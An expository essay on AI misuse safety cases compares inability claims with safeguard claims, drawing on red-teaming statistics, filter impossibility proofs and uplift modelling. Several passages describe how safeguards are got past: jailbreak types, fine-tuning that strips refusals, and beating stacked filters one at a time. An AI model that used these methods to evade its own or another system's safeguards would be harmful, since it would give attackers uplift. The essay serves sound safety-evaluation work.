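# Are claims about what an AI model cannot do the only safety claims that hold against adversarial users?

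## Inability claims and safeguard claims

Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm against its developer's wishes, so the adversary is the user. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's approach to severe harms, gives the example of a hacker who gets a model's help in attacking critical infrastructure. The paper separates misuse from misalignment, where the system itself knowingly acts against its developer's intent, and from mistakes.

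Some misuse is already routine. Criminals use general-purpose AI in cyberattacks, and underground marketplaces sell ready-made AI tools that lower the skill an attack takes, according to a press release for the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) carried by the Australian newswire AAP. The cases that weigh most on a decision to release a model are rarer and much worse. In published safety frameworks, some developers name in advance the capabilities that would worry them most, such as the ability to help people with basic technical training make and deploy biological or nuclear weapons. According to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, these frameworks treat such capabilities as an intolerable risk unless sufficient safeguards are in place. A developer can therefore defend a release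 either by arguing that the model lacks the capability or by conceding the capability and arguing that the safeguards are sufficient.

Both arguments concern uplift, which is how much a model raises a person's chance of carrying out a harmful act compared with the other tools that person has. In one method described by the Frontier Model Forum, testers ask novices to carry out a safe simulation of the core steps of an attack, some with the model and some without, and compare the success rates. If 10 in 100 novices succeed with only a search engine and 12 in 100 succeed with a search engine and the model, the uplift is two percentage points, even if the model's answers look alarming. Uplift also depends on the user's expertise, since a model that helps a beginner a lot may not help a professional at all.

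### The robber and the diamond

A developer can set out such an argument in full in a safety case, a structured argument with supporting evidence that a system is safe enough in a given setting. The format comes from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into an objective, arguments, evidence and a scope. The objective defines "safe enough"; in the paper's example, the yearly chance of an event that kills 1,000 or more people must stay below one in ten million. The arguments connect that objective to the evidence, which may be test results, expert judgement or records of company procedure. The scope states the conditions under which the conclusion holds, including who has access to the system and which protections are running. Reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the developer shows otherwise.

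*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments that a safety case can contain into four kinds: inability, control, trustworthiness and deference. It explains them using the example of why a robber will not steal a diamond.

A developer who makes an inability argument claims that an AI system is too weak to cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even on an unmonitored server with plenty of computing power, and even if the developer published it with every restriction removed. Similarly, one could argue that an infant who cannot walk yet is unable to rob a room, whether or not anyone has locked it.

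A control argument is like arguing that a diamond is safe because the robber is in jail. He could take the diamond if he were free, so its safety depends on the jail. Similarly, an AI system might be able to help develop a weapon of mass destruction if it had unrestricted access to the internet, but the developer has put it under monitoring that prevents this.

A third robber is an adult and free, but does not steal. To make a trustworthiness argument, a developer has to show that an AI system is like this robber. The system must behave well in testing and keep doing so after release, in situations that no tester tried.

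Finally, a deference argument relies on the word of a credible AI advisor, much as one might rely on the head of a security company to vouch that a diamond is safe. Showing that the advisor is credible first requires a trustworthiness argument, so deference adds little to the question of whether a user can get harmful help from a model. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move through the four kinds of argument in roughly this order as AI systems become more powerful.

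Clymer and colleagues built the scheme to cover AI systems that act against people as well as people who misuse AI systems. Applied to misuse alone, it divides an ordinary chatbot's defences between trustworthiness and control. Training a model to refuse harmful requests supports a trustworthiness argument, and they list robustness to jailbreaks as one of the behaviours under that heading. Input filters, output filters and monitoring fall under control.

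A jailbreak is a way of using a model that gets past its safeguards. Examples in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* include writing the request in Morse code or in a language that is scarce in the training data, opening the prompt with made-up examples of a model complying, and splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking questions asked in separate conversations. According to the report, many leading models now resist most of these methods, but people keep finding new ones. Some jailbreaks work for only a single question, while a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests, so an attacker who has found one doesn't have to start again for each request.

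The difference between a refusal and a filter doesn't matter much to a jailbreaker, because both block access to something the model can do. One jailbreak may also defeat both at once, as Clymer and colleagues suggest could happen with a model and the "watchdog" models that supervise it. It therefore makes sense to group the trustworthiness and control arguments about misuse as safeguard claims, where a "safeguard" is anything that stops a capable model from providing useful help with misuse.

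Safeguards include more than refusals and filters. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that trains its model to refuse harmful requests and runs classifiers, separate AI systems that block harmful requests and answers. The developer also checks users' identities, bans repeat offenders, reports the worst of them to the police, pays for reported jailbreaks and retrains its models every 24 hours to fix vulnerabilities. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, sorts such measures by function in its guidance, *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. System safeguards prevent people who already have access from getting harmful behaviour out of the model, access safeguards keep dangerous people from using it, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two working over time.

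A usage policy is weaker because it is only a rule until something enforces it. The AI Security Institute advises developers to turn each rule into a testable requirement. For example, "Users are not allowed to use the model for malicious cyberattacks" becomes "safeguards must prevent users from being able to" use it for such attacks. The requirement should preferably also state which attackers the developer has in mind.

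### The two claims stated precisely

An inability claim is the claim that no realistic way of using the model, even with every safeguard removed, gives uplift above a stated threshold. A safeguard claim is the claim that no attacker within stated limits on time, skill, money and computing power can get uplift above that threshold from the model as deployed.

A little notation brings out the difference. Let *w* be a way of using the model, *u(w)* the uplift it gives towards a specified harm, and *c(w)* the effort an attacker must spend to use the model in that way once the safeguards are running. Let *T* be the threshold of acceptable uplift and *E* the limit of effort. Then:

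- Inability claim: *u(w)* < *T* for every realistic *w*.
- Safeguard claim: *u(w)* < *T* for every realistic *w* with *c(w)* ≤ *E*.

If the first statement is true, the second is true for any *E*, and the developer doesn't need safeguards against that harm. The second is worth making only when the first is false or in doubt. In the 2025 safety case, Clymer and colleagues explicitly assume that the unprotected model, one trained to answer every request, gives meaningful uplift, so they rule out an inability case from the start.

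An inability claim or a safeguard claim means little until the developer specifies its terms. For an inability claim, these include the person and the harm. The UK AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* splits the risk of cyberattack into combinations of an attacker, a method and a target, such as a technical non-expert who uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer must also define "realistic". In their illustration, Buhl and colleagues allow for a year of expected gains from better prompting and supporting software and for a set amount of further training, after which the developer must write a new safety case.

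A safeguard claim needs the same details, plus a limit on effort. The 2025 safety case by Clymer and colleagues is about novices, whom they define as individuals with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. They count an attempt at misuse once a novice has put more than two weeks into it. Their headline claim is that, "given safeguards", the assistant does not pose a risk above some level of expected harm. The claim does not mention effort, but the effort attackers need is one of the quantities used to estimate that harm.

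A safety case can also use both kinds of claim. The AI Security Institute expects safeguard arguments to keep relying on some inability claims, because a developer whose safeguards stop human misusers still has to show that the system is not capable enough to cause harm intentionally.

### A secret recipe

A restaurant with one secret, its hot sauce recipe, might want a chatbot for its customers and have two models to choose from. The first has never been exposed to the recipe, in its training data or anywhere else. The second has learned it from the kitchen's records, and the restaurant has told the model not to reveal it.

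The restaurant can try to make an inability claim about the first model. Customers can't extract a recipe the model doesn't contain, even if they plead, write in Morse code or switch off every filter, but they might still get the model to work it out. A model trained on thousands of cookbooks could come close if given the ingredients from the label and asked for fifty candidate sauces. So the restaurant has to test what the model can do at its best. This is called elicitation, and it involves better prompts, useful tools, more computing time and perhaps further training on similar sauces. Testers who do this half-heartedly will underestimate the model, which is called under-elicitation. They also need to compare the result with what people can do without the model. If a decent cook with a shelf of cookbooks gets just as close to the sauce, the model has given no uplift.

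With the second model, the restaurant has to make a safeguard claim. It can add a classifier that blocks any answer listing the ingredients, and it can bar customers who keep asking. A determined customer might ask for the recipe as a poem, or ask on Monday whether the sauce contains mango and on Tuesday how long the peppers ferment. To test its defences, the restaurant hires a red team, a group of people or programs that attack a system to find its weaknesses. Suppose the red team extracts two of the eleven ingredients in forty hours. The restaurant then has some evidence about customers of similar skill who try for about forty hours. It is less clear what the restaurant can infer about a rival chain that tries for a thousand hours.

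If the restaurant published both models for anyone to download, the classifier and the bans would stay on its own servers, and the second model would have only its trained refusals left. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes such refusals as much easier to remove once people have a copy of the model, since they can train it further to undo them. The first model would still lack the recipe until someone supplied it.

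The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) makes much the same distinction among developers' methods. Some methods aim to keep a model from acquiring harmful knowledge, for instance by filtering its training data. Others shape its responses to stop users from eliciting such knowledge. The Forum adds that people can get around the first group by supplying the missing knowledge later, in a prompt or through fine-tuning (further training on extra data).

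Unlearning, which is training that aims to suppress or erase particular knowledge in a finished model, is hard to classify. The Frontier Model Forum lists it among the limits on capability, while the 2024 framework of Clymer and colleagues puts it in the "control" category. The two definitions above suggest testing it by trying to restore the knowledge. If a little fine-tuning is enough, the unlearning was working as a safeguard, but if serious attempts fail, it may support an inability claim.

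The vocabulary varies from paper to paper. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 112 studies and proposed a class of "capability-limited" claims that is much broader than inability in the sense used above. The class covers limits that a developer imposes from outside, such as disabled tools, blocked network access and filters, as well as "intrinsic" limits, including refusals trained into the model. Both of the restaurant's chatbots could be called capability-limited under that usage, even though the second is able to give away the recipe and so has no inability in the narrower sense. When a developer announces that a model "cannot" help with some harm, readers therefore need to check which sense the developer intends.

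Shah and colleagues use the narrower sense. They recognise two kinds of safety case against misuse, "inability" and "red teamed", and support both by having testers try to misuse the model without doing real harm. Testing with the safeguards off shows whether the model has the dangerous capability, and testing with them on shows how hard that capability is to reach. They think the failure of a developer's own testers to cause harm is not enough on its own to show that an outsider would fail too, because "a bad actor may put in much more effort than we do". To compensate, when they test safeguards they give the red team extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the defences or filters with loosened settings.

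## The case that only inability claims hold

A bad actor may try harder than any tester. One argument starts from this worry but goes much further, concluding that once a model is capable of serious harm, its developer has no safety claim left that deserves trust. The argument has five premises.

1. Safeguards leave the dangerous capability in the model.
2. Attackers choose their inputs after the defence is in place and need one success, while the defender has to stop every attempt.
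3. Users together spend more effort on attacks than any red team can.
4. Usage policies bind only the people who obey them.
5. Removing the safeguards cannot make an inability claim false, because the claim already assumes they are gone.

The first four premises are reasons to distrust any figure for *c(w)*, the effort an attacker needs. Those reasons don't apply to an inability claim, which is only about *u(w)*, the uplift.

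### The capability stays in the model

The restaurant's second chatbot still contains the sauce recipe after the restaurant has told it to keep the recipe secret. Experiments suggest that real models also retain harmful knowledge they refuse to share. Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2025), in *Illusory Safety*, fine-tuned a smaller version of DeepSeek's R1 and the strongest models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then let customers fine-tune. Before fine-tuning, the models refused almost every request in a benchmark of harmful requests, and none scored above 6% for harmfulness. Afterwards, they all scored above 80% and rarely refused. A few thousand training examples are unlikely to have taught the models everything they now answered, so most of the knowledge was probably already in the models. However, the benchmark measures how specific and convincing an answer is, which is weaker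 evidence than a demonstration of uplift, and all of these models are now old.

Fine-tuning is only one way to get past a model's refusals. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) adds jailbreaks and the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Hackers or an insider who stole the weights would have the model without the developer's filters.

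A usage policy alone adds nothing to *c(w)* for someone who intends to break it. In their 2024 framework, Clymer and colleagues give "companies with fine-tuning access will follow the terms of service" as an example of an assumption that a developer must justify before resting a safety case on it. That assumption is a poor one for the people a misuse argument is meant to cover, though it may be reasonable for a hospital under contract.

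### One success against every attempt

In *Why Information Security is Hard*, Anderson makes a classic version of this point about ordinary software. He imagines a large program with a huge number of bugs. The attacker is one man with a day job. The defender works for an army and has the source code, dozens of PhDs and ten thousand times as many hours of testing. The defender finds far more bugs than the attacker, but probably not the particular bug the attacker found, because different testers find different bugs.

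Anderson also lists ways around this problem. One repair may remove many bugs at once, or the part of the system that matters for security may be small enough to check completely. The first has a counterpart in language models, since retraining a classifier on one jailbreak may also block similar ones. The second looks much harder to achieve for a chatbot, which accepts any text a user types.

How much the asymmetry matters depends on the harm. One leaked answer is enough to reveal a secret recipe. A novice trying to build a weapon would probably need many answers over several weeks, and each request would give the developer another chance to detect the attempt through monitoring. For harms like that, the premise is strongest when the attacker's one success is a universal jailbreak.

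### What 3,000 clean hours prove

Clymer and colleagues warn that users may together put more effort into finding jailbreaks than evaluators did, in which case good behaviour during testing may not last. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, compare test sets of hundreds or thousands of queries with deployments that process billions a day. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in a million queries, a test of 1,000 queries has about a 0.1% chance of eliciting one, but a billion queries will produce about 1,000.

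The same reasoning applies to hours of red-teaming. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a red team spends 3,000 hours attacking a model and finds no universal jailbreak. Suppose also that finds would come independently at a constant rate of *r* per hour. The chance of finding nothing in 3,000 hours is then e^(−3000*r*). The 95% upper bound on *r* is the rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

e^(−3000*r*) = 0.05, so *r* = ln(20)/3000 ≈ 3/3000, or one find per 1,000 hours.

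Statisticians call the shortcut the rule of three. After *n* clean trials, the bound is about 3/*n*. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces the rule to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. If attackers then spend a million hours on the model, the clean test is compatible with up to about 1,000 finds.

That figure is only a bound, because the same test result is also compatible with a rate of zero, at which nobody would ever find a jailbreak. Estimating the rate requires some belief about it before testing. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, made such an estimate for software in settings such as aircraft and trains. They show that if an observer starts from a particular kind of ignorance about the rate and sees *t₀* hours without failure, the chance of another *t* hours without failure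 is *t₀*/(*t₀* + *t*). After 3,000 clean hours, the chance of another 3,000 is 50%, and the chance of another million is about 0.3%. By this calculation, somebody will almost certainly find a jailbreak. But the starting assumption gives no special weight to rates at or near zero, so a developer with independent grounds for trusting the defence would dispute the result.

Longer testing doesn't easily solve this problem. To lower the bound to one find in a million attacker hours, the red team would need three million hours without a find, three times as many hours as the attackers spend.

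The figure of 1,000 also rests on several assumptions, which can fail in different directions:

- *The rate is constant.* If people run out of good ideas, finds slow down and 1,000 is too high. If attackers share methods or get better tools, it is too low.
- *The defence stays the same.* If the developer repairs weaknesses after release, 1,000 is too high, unless a repair opens a new hole.
- *Attackers are as skilled as the testers.* If most of them are worse, 1,000 is too high. If the few who matter are better, it may be too low.
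- *Attackers try the same sorts of things.* Kaur points out that a clean result on one set of inputs puts no limit at all on the failure rate for another set, unless something links the two. If attackers have an approach that no tester thought of, the true number could be far above 1,000.
- *Each hour of testing is a fresh trial.* Testers who share ideas cover less ground than their hours suggest, which makes 1,000 too low. Attackers duplicate work too, so 1,000 finds might be a single jailbreak that 1,000 people discovered separately.
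- *The count of hours is right.* In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an account of a large red-teaming programme at Anthropic, the total is an estimate from usage logs and a survey, and the testers' own reports may overstate the time they spent. If the true figure in the invented example were 1,500 hours, the bound would double to 2,000 finds.

Developers can repair weaknesses, which the argument tends to overlook. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) models a developer who looks for weaknesses in rounds. A given weakness has some minimum chance of repair in each round, and this chance may shrink as the weakness gets harder to find. The developer still repairs it eventually, with probability 1, provided that the minimum chances add up to infinity over all rounds. If the chance in round *t* is 1/*t*, starting with the second round, the weakness survives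 *n* rounds with probability 1/*n*, which falls to zero. If the chance is 1/*t*², the sum is finite and the weakness has a 50% chance of surviving forever. Even when eventual repair is certain, it has no deadline, and an attacker may find the weakness first.

Testers can also use a small test to forecast rare failures. Jones and colleagues measure how likely each query is to produce a harmful answer, even when the model nearly always refuses. They take the ten highest probabilities in the test set, fit a line to how these grow with the number of queries, and extend the line to much larger numbers. They used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse came within a factor of ten of the truth. This partly answers the objection about volume. It is less useful against a determined attacker, because the method assumes that later queries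 resemble the test queries, and the misuse experiments simulate adversaries who do not adapt to the model's responses.

Kaur makes the related point that an expert who sends a hundred prompts, each building on the last, has run one trial, not a hundred. But one trial can be strong evidence. Suppose a red-team campaign would fail against a weak system 10% of the time and against a strong one 90% of the time. If it fails, the odds that the system is weak fall by a factor of nine. To know those percentages, a developer has to try the red team on a system with a known weakness, and Kaur finds that laboratories almost never report the result of such a check. Without it, 3,000 hours with no successful attack could mean either that the defence is good or that the red team is poor.

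### What the proofs about filters assume

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) looked for limits that no engineering could remove on filters that judge a text by its meaning. They start from Rice's theorem, the result that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. Because language models read and write programs, no filter can correctly judge everything a model might receive or produce.

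Rice's theorem concerns idealised computers with unlimited memory, so Glukhov and colleagues add a result for texts of limited length. They assume that a model can encode its answer with any reversible code on request and that the user may know how to decode it. A filter that sees only the answer then cannot distinguish harmless text from disguised harmful text, so it would have to block everything to guarantee that nothing harmful gets through. They also show that a user can sometimes assemble a harmful result from answers that are each harmless on their own.

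They acknowledge that their result about disguised answers does not cover a filter that sees the request and the answer together, and that their analysis leaves out methods that read a model's internal states. They also acknowledge that assembling a harmful result takes a user who knows how the parts fit together, which a novice may not.

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) use cryptography to prove that, for some language models, an attacker can write harmful prompts that no efficient filter can tell from innocent ones. They assume that the filter is much faster than the model and cannot see inside it, and that some puzzles take a set amount of computation to solve, with no shortcut. They prove a similar result for filters that check the model's answers. That result holds even if the filter has more computing power than the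 model, in a setting where neither can check directly whether an answer will do harm.

Ball and colleagues design a model specifically for the first proof, and they concede that its behaviour may be contrived. They reply that contrived weaknesses have become real ones before. In 2016, for example, thieves took more than $60 million from a system built on the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum by exploiting a flaw that had seemed mostly of theoretical interest.

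These proofs undermine the claim that a filter will stop every possible attack, but a safeguard claim of the kind defined earlier covers only attackers who spend no more than *E*. To refute it, someone would have to show that such an attacker can get past the filter on a real model. A proof that some specially built model defeats every fast filter doesn't show that. Ball and colleagues also argue that good judgement has to be part of the model itself, not that developers should rely on inability. Such a model would still have the dangerous capability, so its judgement would be one more safeguard.

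### Strong evidence for weak models

The remaining premise is that a jailbreak cannot undermine an inability claim. Clymer and colleagues' method for constructing an inability argument shows why. A red team first lists ways people could use the unrestricted model to cause a catastrophe. It then designs proxy tasks, such as answering a set of questions about developing biological weapons. These are safe tasks chosen so that a model that fails them could not carry out the dangerous plans. Next, the developer fine-tunes the model to do the proxy tasks, for instance on demonstrations by human experts, and checks that it still fails.

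By this stage the developer has given the model everything a jailbreak could give an attacker. If someone publishes a universal jailbreak the day after release, the model will stop refusing, but the test did not depend on refusals.

The developer must also show that fine-tuning reliably brings out what the model can do, that the model will stay incapable for as long as it is in use, and that the red team was about as good as the users at thinking of harmful plans. The third requirement again depends on comparing testers' effort with outsiders' effort, which allows the reply that inability claims share the weakness of safeguard claims.

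Clymer and colleagues rate sixteen safety arguments on three scales. Practicality is how soon a developer could use the argument, maximum strength is how much confidence it could give, and scalability is how powerful a system it could still apply to. They rate tests of dangerous capabilities as follows:

| Scale | Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Practicality | Strong | Needs no fundamental research, and a leading company could do the work within a year |
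| Maximum strength | Strong | Could bring catastrophic risk down to an acceptable level without help from other arguments |
| Scalability | Weak | Would not work for systems able to automate half of cognitive work, by economic value, in a large economy |

Inability claims earn the top mark for strength only if the model fails at dangerous tasks by a wide margin, because better prompts and supporting software may make it more capable after release. Clymer and colleagues give GPT-2, an early and very limited language model, as an example of a system that is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Few people would pay for GPT-2 today, however, and inability claims are hard to scale to more useful models. A system that can do half of a country's cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities, so its developer could not truthfully claim that it lacked them.

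None of the sixteen arguments gets the top rating on all three scales. Monitoring, a safeguard, is among the three rated highest overall.

### Testing before and after safeguards

If a company reports only that its finished model scored badly on dangerous tasks, readers can't tell whether the model was unable to do them or refused to try. Bowen and colleagues therefore want companies to publish results with safeguards both off and on. To test with safeguards off, a company may have to build a version of the model that refuses nothing. Bowen and colleagues describe the results with safeguards on as only a lower bound on possible harm, since testers cannot find every jailbreak. They add that the results with safeguards off are also imperfect, because testers may fail to bring out a model's full capability.

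Together, the two sets give four possible outcomes:

| | With safeguards, it refuses consistently | With safeguards, it often complies |
|---|---|---|
| Without safeguards, testers find no dangerous capability | Probably safe to offer online or to publish for download | May be safe to release, but the safeguards need work before a more capable model arrives |
| Without safeguards, testers find a dangerous capability | May be safe to offer online with restrictions, but not to publish for download | Not safe to release in any form without stronger safeguards |

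Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, tried the scheme on four models. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they measured capability with chemistry questions mild enough that the models would answer them. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone making a chemical weapon might send. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70–75% of the chemistry questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%, a difference that a capability test alone would have missed. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with fewer than 15%. A refusal test alone would not have shown that it got only 45% of the chemistry right, so a jailbreak of o1 would probably have given an attacker more.

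In early 2025, companies rarely published test results both for a model with safeguards on and for a version that seldom refused. Bowen and colleagues found that OpenAI had published both for o1, while Anthropic had reported only tests of a version that seldom refused and Google only tests with safeguards on.

### How much credit safeguards deserve

The US government's demand over Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 showed that the answer has practical consequences. People who accept most of the five premises still reach different answers.

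The mildest version of this view is that inability claims are stronger than other safety claims. The 2024 ratings by Clymer and colleagues support this while a model is far from dangerous. But Clymer and colleagues don't support a stronger version, because they also rate monitoring highly and expect developers to move on to other arguments as models improve.

A second view is that safeguards deserve partial credit. Bowen and colleagues accept that a dangerous model with reliable refusals may be safe to offer online, provided that its developer restricts access and protects the weights. Glukhov and colleagues are much more pessimistic about filters, but they don't give up on safeguards. They compare filtering to other unsolvable problems in computer security, which engineers manage by controlling who has access and monitoring what users do.

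The harshest view is that safeguards deserve no credit, and Murphy and colleagues come closest to it. They want risk assessors to treat refusal as "illusory" and assume that the model will help with any request as well as it can. They also write that, unless defences improve, models with sufficiently dangerous capabilities cannot be safely deployed. But they are writing about models that users can fine-tune, and they urge developers to add simple output filters, which would have stopped their own attacks on the three closed models and would force attackers to be more sophisticated. Ball and colleagues do not accept a filter outside the model as a guarantee of safety, but they would give some credit to judgement within the model.

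None of these authors defends the harshest view without qualification, and the five premises do not establish it without a sixth, that people who want to cause serious harm will get past the safeguards with the time, skill and money they have. The calculation about 3,000 clean hours does not establish this premise, because a test result consistent with 1,000 jailbreaks is also consistent with there being none.

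## The case that attacker effort can be measured

Whether would-be attackers have enough time, skill and money to get past a safeguard is an empirical question, and some researchers think developers can answer it well enough to decide whether to release a model. On this view, a breakable safeguard is adequate if misuse takes so much time, skill or money that very few of the people who attempt it get useful help.

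The idea is older than language models. Reliability engineers measure a machine's reliability by how long it runs before it fails. Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, argued that running time is a poor measure of security, because a system that nobody attacks may never suffer a breach. They suggested measuring the attacker's effort instead, including money, time, experience and ability. Given enough data, an engineer could estimate the chance that a system withstands a given amount of effort. They called the proposal tentative and advised starting with systems that need only modest security, since other systems suffer too few breaches to study.

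Nobody can wait for enough disasters to estimate the rate of catastrophic misuse. Red-teaming partly solves this problem, because testers can defeat a safeguard many times without harming anyone, and the developer can record how long each success took.

Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, argue that probability applies to attackers, although some security experts object that attackers act deliberately. Their reason is that the defender doesn't know when the next successful attack will come, however well the attacker knows his own plan. They concede that some attacks are much easier to forecast than others, since vandalism by large crowds produces plenty of data and a one-off attack by a hostile government produces almost none.

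Developers already use limits on attacker effort when they protect model weights from theft. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) discusses one framework that refers to security levels drawn up by RAND, a research organisation. At one of these levels, a system can "likely" stop most attackers who are about as capable as one skilled person with several weeks and up to $10,000. The paper supports the precise description of the attacker but argues that "likely" should be replaced with a probability.

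### From red-team hours to expected harm

The 2025 safety case by Clymer and colleagues, some of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, shows how a developer could turn red-team results into such a probability. The institute's summary of the work, *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, gives the motive, which is that a developer who can set a threshold for measured safeguard strength can make release decisions openly on the basis of tests.

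The developer begins with one route to harm, such as a novice trying to write a particular kind of computer virus. Experts write a set of requests that represents what the novice would need to ask. A red team then tries to get answers from the model with its safeguards on. Testers can reword a request, break it into parts and choose which requests to attempt first. A grader scores each result from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unguarded model would give. This produces a curve for each tester, showing how many requests they had fulfilled after a given time spent evading safeguards.

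Banning testers' accounts would waste their time, so the developer measures the effect of bans separately. When the system would have banned a tester, it notifies them and adds a penalty to their recorded time. A second red team finds out how large the penalty should be by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks. Experts then adjust the figure for illegal methods that paid testers can't use.

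The developer combines the curves, extrapolates them and feeds them into an "uplift model", which estimates the harm that the AI assistant adds. Its central formula is:

expected yearly harm = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the average damage from a successful attempt, *f*(*t*) describes how long people persist, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success for someone who persists for time *t*. The integral averages the chance of success over attempts of every length. To find the uplift, the developer calculates the harm expected with the guarded assistant and subtracts the harm expected if nobody had released it.

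Safeguards change *p*(*t*) by making the same progress take longer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a novice using the unguarded model makes five useful requests a day and has a 10% chance of success after 200 requests, or 40 days. If the red-team curves imply that getting 200 answers past the safeguards takes another 60 days, the novice needs 100 days to reach the same 10%. If one attempt in five lasts 40 days but only one in fifty lasts 100 days, the safeguards cut the number of people who reach that 10% chance by a factor of ten, even though anyone who kept trying could eventually get the answers.

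Finally, the developer compares the estimate with a threshold of acceptable harm and doesn't release the assistant if the estimate is too high. After release, the red team keeps working, for months if necessary, and searches the internet and black markets for jailbreaks that real attackers could use. If the forecast rises towards the threshold, the developer has one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues say the one-month limit is arbitrary. Because the developer has a procedure for withdrawing the safeguard claim, it doesn't have to predict every future jailbreak at launch.

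### A thousand would-be attackers

A simpler calculation shows what the model is sensitive to. It replaces delays with the share of attackers who get past the safeguards, and all its numbers are invented. Suppose that 1,000 people a year attempt some serious harm. Without the model, 0.1% succeed, which is one person. With an unguarded model, 1.1% succeed, which is eleven people, so the model adds ten successes. If only some of the attackers get past the safeguards:

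added successes = attackers × increase in chance of success × share who get past

| Situation | Share who get past | Added successes per year |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 100% | 1,000 × 0.01 × 1 = 10 |
| Safeguards working as tested | 5% | 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.5 |
| Someone publishes a jailbreak | 80% | 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.8 = 8 |

The result is the number of attackers multiplied by the share who get past the safeguards and by the model's effect on their chances, so doubling any of the three doubles the result. Only the share who get past differs between rows, and a single forum post could raise it sixteenfold overnight.

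If the developer will tolerate one added success a year, the red team needs to show that fewer than 10% of attackers will have a working jailbreak. This is a much more modest target than showing that nobody can find one, which the calculation about 3,000 clean hours might suggest is necessary.

The other inputs can still undermine the claim. If 3,000 people try instead of 1,000, working safeguards still allow 1.5 added successes, which is over the limit. Experts have little evidence for estimating how many people will try. The 5% who get past the safeguards may also be unusually capable. If the model raises their chance of success by five percentage points instead of one, they account for 2.5 added successes even with only 1,000 attempts. Clymer and colleagues call their version a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They suggest cautious estimates but warn that too much caution would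 produce false alarms. An inability claim needs fewer of these guesses, because if the model barely changes anyone's chance of success, the number of people who try and the number who get past the safeguards matter much less.

Some risk models leave out the share of attackers who get past an AI model's safeguards. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) acknowledges that an attacker's access to the AI model's help depends on whether they can get around its safeguards, and lists this as something to model explicitly as safeguards improve.

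### What a second layer is worth

Developers usually stack several safeguards, so that one may catch what another misses. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". The usual argument for layers is that their failure rates multiply. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, a paper on methods of making AI systems behave well, Dung and Mai (2025) imagine ten protections that each fail 10% of the time. If they fail independently, all ten fail at once one time in ten billion. But if they always fail together, the combination still fails 10% of the time, so nine of them are useless.

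Most real layers fall somewhere in between. For two layers that miss shares *p₁* and *p₂* of the same attacks, the share that gets past both is:

*p₁p₂* + *ρ*√(*p₁*(1 − *p₁*)*p₂*(1 − *p₂*))

where *ρ* is the correlation between their failures. If each layer misses 10%, the pair misses 1% when *ρ* is 0, but 5.5% when *ρ* is 0.5. Littlewood and Strigini write that claims of independent failure are "rarely (if ever) correct". They point to experiments in which different versions of the same software tended to fail together. The combined systems were still a lot more reliable than a single version, so the extra versions were worth having, though not as much as multiplication would suggest.

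AI safeguards can show the same pattern. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested two AI judges that each missed 10.5% of dangerous actions by AI agents. 5.2% of the actions got past both judges, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. When a judge was combined with a set of fixed rules, the joint miss rate was close to what independence would predict. However, Yang used fixed test cases, and a real attacker can adapt.

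Multiplying the failure rates of separate filters can overstate the effort an adaptive attacker needs. Suppose two filters each miss one in 100 variations of a harmful request, and that they fail independently. One variation in 10,000 then gets past both. An attacker who can only see whether the final answer arrives needs about 10,000 tries to find it. An attacker who can tell which filter blocked a request may be able to beat each filter separately in about 100 tries and then combine the two solutions, for a total of about 200 tries, twice as many as for a single filter. *Heterogeneity as a form of obscurity, and its usefulness* (Cowan, 2003), a post on a security mailing list, gives the same estimate for an intelligent adversary facing two different systems. Either attacker can reuse a variation that works, so the one-in-10,000 rate no longer applies to their later requests.

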